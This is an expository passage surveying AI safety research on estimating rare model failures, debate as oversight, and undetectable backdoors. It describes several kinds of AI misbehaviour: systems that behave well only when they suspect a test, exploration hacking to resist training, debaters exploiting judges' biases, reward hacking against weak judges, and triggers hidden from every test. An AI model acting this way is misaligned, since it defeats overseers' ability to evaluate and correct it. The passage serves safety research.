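Srivastava also claims that access to a model's internals gets round the problem. The evaluator would use a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs it takes to be triggers. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of triggers that it flags, $\alpha_0$ the share of ordinary inputs that it leaves alone, and $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. To estimate the average loss in use to within an error *e* with 95% confidence, the claimed sample size is about

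$$\frac{99}{\gamma^2 e^2}$$

This would help less than it seems to. The evaluator needs samples from real use, and having them would already remove much of the original difficulty. The sample size also grows as 1/*e*², whereas the rule of three grows only as 1/*p*. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of one in 100 million would take about 1.5 × 10^18 samples, five billion times as many as the rule of three. Such a probe wrongly flags a tenth of ordinary inputs, so a rare trigger barely raises the share of inputs it flags.

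The proof also contains a mistake, so the claim about internals is unproven. In the step that corrects the measured losses for the probe's errors, the last line drops a factor equal to the share of inputs that are triggers. Suppose triggers make up 10% of inputs and always cause a loss of 1, and nothing else causes any loss. The true average loss is 0.1, but with the same 90% probe the proof's formulas settle at about 0.012, however many samples the evaluator collects.

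The paper is a single-author preprint with other signs of haste. An abandoned calculation remains in the middle of one proof. In an extension to partly visible triggers, the adaptive bound falls to zero in the case where it should match the main theorem. The bound for fixed testing is more trustworthy, because it uses a standard two-case argument that takes a few lines to check. Its factor of 1/4 could even be 1/2.

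### Estimating an event too rare to sample

A probe can still flag a trigger only if the model receives an input that contains it. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed a more ambitious use of a model's internals, which is to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without finding an input that produces one.

Its example is an AI engineering assistant with a detector that checks each suggested action. Suppose the detector calls an action catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and each respect is extreme for 1% of inputs. No feasible sample will contain all 20 together. But a few thousand inputs are enough to measure each one separately, and multiplying gives

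$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

This estimate assumes that the 20 are independent. If one internal feature drives them all, the true figure is 1%, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the analysis captures the relationships between the parts.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considers a hypothetical model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. If we treat the function as random, it is one in 2^256.

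The Alignment Research Center hopes that such estimates could expose a system that behaves well only because it suspects a test. No matter how well the system recognises tests, it will occasionally mistake one for real use. Its probability of a catastrophic act during testing would then be tiny, but still much higher than that of a harmless system, which would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. A rough estimate could be enough to distinguish them. The method fails if the system would act only on one particular input that the testers cannot construct, or if it knows of harmful actions that the detector cannot recognise.

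Wu and Hilton compare two approaches to a general task they call low-probability estimation. Given a model *M*, an input *x* drawn from a precisely specified distribution, and a yes-or-no property *C* of the output, the task is to estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) is "yes" when that probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

The first is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution *q* that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If *P* is the original distribution,

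$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\; C(M(x))\right]$$

Suppose a storm coincides with a line fault in one in a million grid decisions, and a simulator produces the combination in one in ten runs. Each such run gets a weight of 1/100,000. If the system fails in half of them, 5% of all runs end in failure, and multiplying that by the weight gives the correct failure rate of one in two million.

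The estimate is right on average, but an individual estimate can be badly wrong. If the simulator never produces an input that causes a failure, the estimate is zero, which doesn't rule anything out. Testers can get a bound from a run without failures by multiplying 3/*n* by the largest weight that any failing input could have. But the weights average 1 over samples from *q*, so the largest weight over all inputs is at least 1, and a bound that allows for failures anywhere is never better than the one from ordinary testing. To get a better bound, the testers have to know in advance that failures occur only where *q* samples more heavily than *P*. The 300 staged trials on the grid relied on that knowledge.

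The second approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations (the numbers its internal units compute) on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and estimates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the rare output. It doesn't search for failing inputs. Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns *n* recorded activations into *n*² synthetic ones.

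The same method works with grid records. Suppose that of 1,000 records, ten show very high load, ten show a failed line, and none show both. Pairing every load reading with every line reading gives a million combinations, of which 100 have both problems, so the estimated rate of both occurring together is one in 10,000. The true rate could be much higher if hot weather causes both problems, or it could be zero if operators always cut the load when a line fails. The operator can't determine which is true from the 1,000 records alone.

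### What the experiments found

Wu and Hilton tested these ideas on transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with only one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token, a word or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. They drew each input's tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each model and distribution, they ran about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once under ordinary sampling.

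They tried two kinds of importance sampling. One raised the probability of each token separately, according to how much it pushed the model towards the target. The other took a random walk through whole strings, changing one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that matter only in combination. The token-by-token method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Both beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat a baseline that fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. That baseline was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

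This ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their score was undefined for estimates of zero, which several methods often produced, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which aren't available when assessing a real system. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison on the same models and distributions with a score that can handle zeros. Both kinds of importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never did, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events.

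Parulekar and Liu also add a third method, which breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones:

$$\Pr[s \ge L_K] \;=\; \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[\,s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\,]$$

*s* measures how close an internal state comes to producing the target token, and the levels $L_k$ rise in steps from minus infinity to the point where the state produces it. Suppose the method starts with 1,000 typical internal states and keeps the 100 that come closest. It copies these, changes the copies slightly at random without letting any fall below the level reached, and again keeps the closest tenth. If the target appears after nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1^9, or one in a billion, although each round involved only a one-in-ten event.

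With a score that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat it with a score that penalizes underestimates much more, because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate. An operator worried about catastrophe would probably prefer overestimates. But a tendency to overestimate on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee an overestimate on a new system, and the hot weather example shows how the same pairing method could give a figure that is far too low.

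Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety. It explores a fitted distribution of internal states, which may have the wrong shape in the tails and may include states that no actual text could produce. The size of each estimator's error also varied widely from token to token, with a typical spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The "true" probabilities used to check the estimates are themselves imprecise for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in four billion runs. For a system that could not practically be run billions of times, there would be no such figures to check an estimate against.

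Real catastrophes are also much more complicated than one token after a random string, and some newer work deals with complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell et al., 2026) estimates how often repeated sampling from one fixed prompt would give a harmful answer. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then reweights the results, which takes far fewer samples than ordinary testing. This is importance sampling again, so the method still has to produce the harmful answers it counts.

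### How far can analysis replace sampling?

The Alignment Research Center wants to go further and calculate the probability from the network's weights. A simple version does this without running the network on any input. It starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and works out the mean and covariance after each layer in turn, up to the output, treating the activations at every layer as if they followed a bell curve.

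The Center's own counterexample shows how a layer-by-layer estimate can be too low. Let *h* be a complicated function that gives 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The first layer computes *h*(*x*) and passes it on with *x*. The second layer computes *h*(*x*) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the output is always 1. But an estimate that can't model *h* treats the two results as independent coin tosses and puts the probability of a match at 50%. If an output of 1 stood for a collapse, the estimate would be half the true probability. If 20 such pairs all had to match, the collapse would still be certain, but the estimate would be about one in a million.

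No efficient method can be accurate for every network, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The Center uses logical formulas to illustrate what might still be possible. Three conditions each rule out one-eighth of all assignments of "true" and "false" to five variables. Treating the conditions as independent gives an estimate that (7/8)^3, or 67%, of assignments satisfy all three. The correct figure is 62.5%. This kind of estimate is reasonable for a random formula, even one with hundreds of conditions, but it could be hopelessly wrong for a formula that somebody chose because a particular assignment satisfies it.

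A trained network is more like the chosen formula, because training selected its weights. The Center hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random and then add the information that training used to shape it, so that the estimate accounts for whatever the network has learned. It doesn't yet have a method for doing this.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, makes progress on the random case by studying simple layered networks before any training. It shows, in theory and in experiments, that calculating the expected output without sampling can be substantially more efficient than running the network on random inputs. Parulekar and Liu report that the method tracks summary statistics of the activations through the layers and can also beat sampling on rare events. But the method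 benefits from weights that really are random, and nobody has shown similar gains for a trained language model.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a more practical method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and it works on large commercial models. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once might still produce harmful behaviour on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's chance of producing that behaviour its elicitation probability. A test that records only "refused" can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a trillion. Measuring the probabilities shows which prompts came closest to producing the behaviour, even when none did.

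The forecast uses the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Each probability *p* becomes a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and a straight line relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among many more prompts. A branch of statistics called extreme-value theory provides the justification, because the upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes, and this line corresponds to one of them.

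Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. From one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, the magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the fitted line, it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast for the highest probability is then $10^{-2.7}$, or about 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts, about 1.7% among 100,000, and about 6.5% among a million.

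Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute from a single run of the model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This share rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error over all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

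They also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds when each gets a single attempt. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because small chances add up. Forecasts from tests of 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. The method also did well on power-seeking and self-preservation, but those tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently without a list of options.

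The extrapolation assumes that the worst prompts in the test and the worst prompts in use belong to the same smooth tail. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the harmful behaviour. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores are unaffected by it. In the example above, the forecast for a million prompts would still be 6.5%, although there is a 63% chance that at least one of them contains the phrase. A larger test would help only if it were large enough to include the phrase.

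With only ten data points, the fitted line also depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues never extrapolate by more than three orders of magnitude, because they had to run the larger set to check the forecasts. Getting from 1,000 tests to the 100 million decisions that matter on the grid would mean extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. They also assume that the prompts a model receives in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

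So this method gives an estimate but no upper limit on its error. The same is true of activation extrapolation, the splitting method and, unless the testers know where failures can occur, importance sampling. Of these methods, only counting clean trials bounds the failure probability without such knowledge, and that bound holds only for the distribution the trials came from. An operator can still learn from an estimate that a system is dangerous. If the forecast for next year's worst case is already 50%, it would be reckless to wait for a bound before acting.

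Estimates are also useful where mistakes do little harm. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts, a cheap one that could write many or a more expensive one that wrote better ones. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Choosing the wrong model wastes some computing time, but relying on the same forecasts to approve a power grid controller could cause the grid to fail.

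## Can debate make costly errors cheap to detect?

Counting failures works only if somebody recognises them, and an overseer may lack the time or expertise to tell a sound plan from a disastrous one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two strong AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, usually a person. Training rewards the system that the judge prefers. The judge only has to settle the last point on which the debaters disagree, rather than solve the whole problem.

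Suppose the grid has 30 switches, giving about a billion possible settings, and the operator asks how many would overload a line. Checking one setting takes a minute, so checking them all would take 2,000 years. One AI system, Alice, answers 5,000. She must state how many of the 5,000 have the first switch open and how many have it closed. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks the one he disputes. Alice splits that figure by the second switch, and so on. After 30 rounds a single setting is left, which the judge checks in a minute. If Bob knows the correct counts, he can trace any error down to a single setting where Alice's claim is plainly false.

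*AI safety via debate* proves that a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE when two systems debate for a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the question's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A judge who reads only one system's answer can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if debate can decide a problem, the judge can do it by reading a number of places in the transcript that grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size.

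### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the switch example, Bob needs the correct count at every split, and he may have no faster way to get it than the operator has. If Alice's figures are wrong about only one setting and Bob has to guess at each split which half contains it, he guesses correctly all 30 times in about one in a billion debates.

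In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that experiments with human debaters and judges had made them much less optimistic. They concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debater could have verified with its own resources. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to MA, which contains problems with short proofs that a quick randomised check can verify.

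The difficulty arises even when both debaters know the right answer. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows how to find one in reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She argues that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. The smaller factor is one of roughly 2^1024 candidates, so if he guesses at each split, his chance of finding it is about one in 2^1024. The statement that the judge finally checks will almost certainly be true, and Alice will win.

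This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find in reasonable time. It reproduces the gap that debate was supposed to close, because both systems correctly classify the argument as flawed, but no efficient test exposes the error.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, since Bob could explain to the judge that factors are notoriously hard to find. They were more worried by physics problems about icebergs, circular train tracks and a ball on a string. For all the physics questions they studied, they could build a false argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions,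 some of the accepted subclaims are false, and the debater can use them to support almost anything.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two honest arguments already had about 30 steps each when less than half complete. Whether an argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees many steps, one debater who vouches for them and another who insists that there is a flaw somewhere. If one of an argument's 10,000 steps is false, a random check has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, so the judge would have to check most of the steps to be likely to catch the error.

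The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) comes close to making serious errors easy to detect. One debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and an honest debater can then win with only polynomial computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge without an opponent.

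### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to examining one branch but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims, rather than find the false one. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue, so she has to show where Bob's probabilities are wrong.

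At the start of a round, Bob has already given the current claim a probability $\hat p$. Alice declares this too low (*s* = 1), about right (*s* = 0) or too high (*s* = −1), and lists her subclaims. Bob gives his probabilities, and a trusted random draw from them fixes which subclaims count as true. A set rule then works out whether the claim would hold in that case (*m* = 1) or not (*m* = 0). Alice receives the following amount, and Bob loses it:

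$$\rho^{-k}\, s\,(m - \hat p)$$

Here *k* is the number of rounds still to come, and ρ, usually above 1, measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. The stakes therefore rise by a factor of ρ each round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the draw. Alice also receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ at the beginning if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument.

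Suppose Alice claims that a control program is safe and supports this with ten subclaims, all of which must be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the program no chance of being safe and says that one subclaim is false but that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She then picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 90% is too low. If the judge examines it next, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows better than Bob where the flaw is.

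Bob's probabilities thus satisfy a form of outcome indistinguishability, with Alice supplying the tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η shrinks as Bob's computing power grows. In the other direction, they prove that an honest Alice earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, a condition that limits its sensitivity to small errors. Alice can therefore collect nearly the full reward only by being right nearly all the time. If these conditions hold on almost all questions and η is $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, then at the game's equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best reply, she is right on more than a share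 1 − 5ε of questions. This is an average over questions, so whether it prevents a disaster still depends on how much harm the remaining errors can do.

The Bob in the proof is a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\, 2^{3q}\, n\, d^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split, *n* is the length of the question, and each gate may run Alice once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to Alice's own effort, because they treat *q* as a fixed number. It can be a very large amount in practice. With ten subclaims per split, a question of 1,000 bits, a ρ of 2 and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 2 × 10^20 runs of Alice for a three-level argument, which has only 1,000 steps at the bottom. Each further level makes the full argument ten times longer and eventually makes Bob only about four times larger, but on these figures Bob stays larger until the argument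 has more than 10^50 steps.

The formula is an upper limit, and a trained network might do Bob's job with much less. But the proof doesn't show how to find such a network. Its construction corrects Bob's probabilities against the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain.

### Arguments that survive small errors

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of them were always wrong, each would be wrong with probability 1/4 and the majority's conclusion would always be wrong, so ρ is 4.

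An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true is less stable. If exactly one subclaim is wrong each time, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, then each is wrong only 10% of the time but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 10. Claims that rule out rare failures tend to have this form, since "no load pattern causes a collapse" is false if even one pattern does. Redundancy makes an argument much more stable. Suppose the argument is that any one of five safeguards would prevent a collapse, and all five work. The conclusion is then wrong only if all five subclaims are wrong at once, so ρ is 1.

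If Alice's argument is less stable than the protocol allows, Bob can defeat it by spreading small doubts over its subclaims, even if it is correct. The protocol then rejects the argument, which Buhl and colleagues describe as returning no answer. False arguments still lose, because the limit on a dishonest Alice's reward doesn't depend on stability. Alice can look for a stable argument for the same conclusion, but she may not find one. Raising the permitted ρ would admit more arguments but weaken the training signal, because developers need on the order of ρ^*d* debates to see a signal. With five levels, that is 32 debates for a ρ of 2 and 100,000 for a ρ of 10.

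The protocol prevents obfuscated arguments from winning, partly by rejecting honest arguments that look like them. How serious this limitation is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful about empirical science and law, where conclusions rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For delicate mathematical steps, they suggest using proof-checking software instead.

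An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition, and the three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

### Getting to the equilibrium

An equilibrium in which Alice is honest is useful only if training reaches it. Buhl and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm exists for games of this type when all the strategies fit in a table, but those of neural networks do not. A model might also need an enormous tree of arguments to defend, step by step, knowledge it has picked up from many examples. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI should centre on learning, because the PSPACE result does not by itself show that a human could supervise models that solve such problems.

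The model might also prevent training from changing it. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, but only if the model tries that behaviour. A debater could avoid certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. Suppose Bob knows a counterargument that would expose a whole class of Alice's errors, but uses it in only one debate in ten million. In 100,000 training debates, there is a 1% chance that he uses it at all. Bob's play may then stop improving, as it would at a real equilibrium, while Alice's errors go unpunished.

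In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers trained models to hold back in this way on AI research and biosecurity tasks. They could detect these models with monitors that read the models' reasoning, with monitors that saw only their actions, and by adding random noise to their weights. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they had picked up the information from their surroundings than when their instructions contained it. The detection results are encouraging for simple cases, but a model that developed the strategy by itself might be harder to catch.

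Buhl and colleagues' safety case still lacks a guarantee against exploration hacking, but they suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the earlier training did not miss much.

### When the judge is wrong

Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but systematic ones don't. Suppose the judge in the switch example always misjudges one setting in a million in Alice's favour. Among a billion settings, there are about 1,000 where this happens, and Alice can place her error at any of them. Bob correctly traces the error to that setting, but the judge rules against him.

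*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a debater can exploit such errors. The researchers generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the reader. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. No trick had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point estimate applies to tricks selected because they worked, and training would also select tricks that work.

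People can still learn something from debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between two statements on little-known scientific topics, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They led about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer produced no improvement. Groups using weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even so, a judge who is right 58% of the time on a two-way choice gives a very noisy training signal.

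AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Larger panels of AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic puzzles, with or without a critic. The critic improved judging in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections.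 In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Training puts more pressure on the judge than a single test does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge and the correct answers used only to measure results. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so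 debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

This depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without the limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of manipulation unless developers restrict the players. They also found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, but that letting the first model answer the critique made up for this.

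In these four experiments the judge could read the whole exchange, so none of them tested whether examining one branch of a very large argument is enough. AI companies may not be relying on debate yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using this sort of oversight protocol in production.

Debaters can serve a purpose the judge doesn't know about even when everything they say is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses debaters who follow the rules and answer honestly but choose what to disclose in the transcript to serve another aim. For example, Alice could defend a sound maintenance plan with an accurate list of the grid's weakest substations, and anyone planning an attack could then read that list.

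## Can a failure be hidden from every efficient test?

Debate depends on an opponent who can find the flaw in an argument. Someone who wants an AI system to fail at a chosen moment will try to hide the failure from both opponents and tests. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, cite a 2022 proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can carry backdoors that no efficient test detects. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, claim that backdoors in a restricted class of networks can be statistically undetectable, meaning that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester find them.

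Suppose one supplier offers the grid operator an honestly trained controller $M$, and another offers a controller $\tilde M$ with such a backdoor, whose trigger brings down the grid. For every efficient test *T*, including tests that read every weight in the model,

$$\Big|\Pr[T(M) = \text{pass}] - \Pr[T(\tilde M) = \text{pass}]\Big| \le \nu$$

where ν is too small to matter in practice. A test that passes 99% of honest controllers also passes about 99% of backdoored ones. An operator who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor before the test should still think so after a pass. So a model can pass every efficient test and still have an input that causes a catastrophe.

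These results are about telling whole models apart before use. The operator can also check each input as it arrives, or clean the model without first testing it for a backdoor.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study the first option as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The game uses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output yes or no, such as rules for when to open a breaker.

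1. The attacker picks a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs:

$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

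4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender may read the function's full description and run the function on random inputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

It matters that the attacker chooses *f* before seeing the trigger. Suppose the rules in the class each open the breaker for exactly one pattern of readings. If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could choose an *f* that opens the breaker for the trigger and an $f^*$ that opens it for some other pattern. This would in effect remove a backdoor instead of adding one, so the defender would see an ordinary rule and an ordinary input in both cases and could only guess.

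With unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension (Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension), which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "open the breaker above load *L*", it is 1, because no such rule opens the breaker at the lower of two loads and leaves it shut at the higher. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

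$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch, although in ordinary testing it would be harder to find. The defender here already has the suspicious input, and a function that departs from normal behaviour on very few inputs has to be a strange member of its class.

To exploit this, the defender runs the function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses only those answers to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and reports a trigger if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. Each batch has at most about a one in five chance of containing an input where the attacker changed the function's answer, so most votes come from clean data. With enough repetitions, the defender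 loses at most about 15 × VC($\mathcal{F}$) × ε of the games. If the grid's rule is a weighted vote over 20 on-off signals, the VC dimension is 21, and a backdoor on one situation in a million goes undetected at most about 0.03% of the time.

A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. For a VC dimension of a billion, the theorem guarantees that the defender does better than chance only if ε is well below one in a billion. Ordinary testing could then miss a backdoor that triggers in one grid situation in a million, even though it triggers too often for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

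### Defence compared with learning

The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can win with confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below one over some fixed polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, use random examples to find a rule with few errors. Any such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

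The reverse does not hold. One counterexample is a collection of functions whose answers come from a huge random table. Nobody can learn one of these functions from a feasible number of examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function that nearly matches the original, and the defender wins by default. In a less trivial version, each function may also overwrite its answer on one input. The defender can read the function's description and check whether the suspicious input is the overwritten one.

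These examples depend on a random table that no computer could store. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, some class of quickly computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They also leave open whether shallow circuits, which are hard to learn under a cryptographic assumption, are efficiently defendable.

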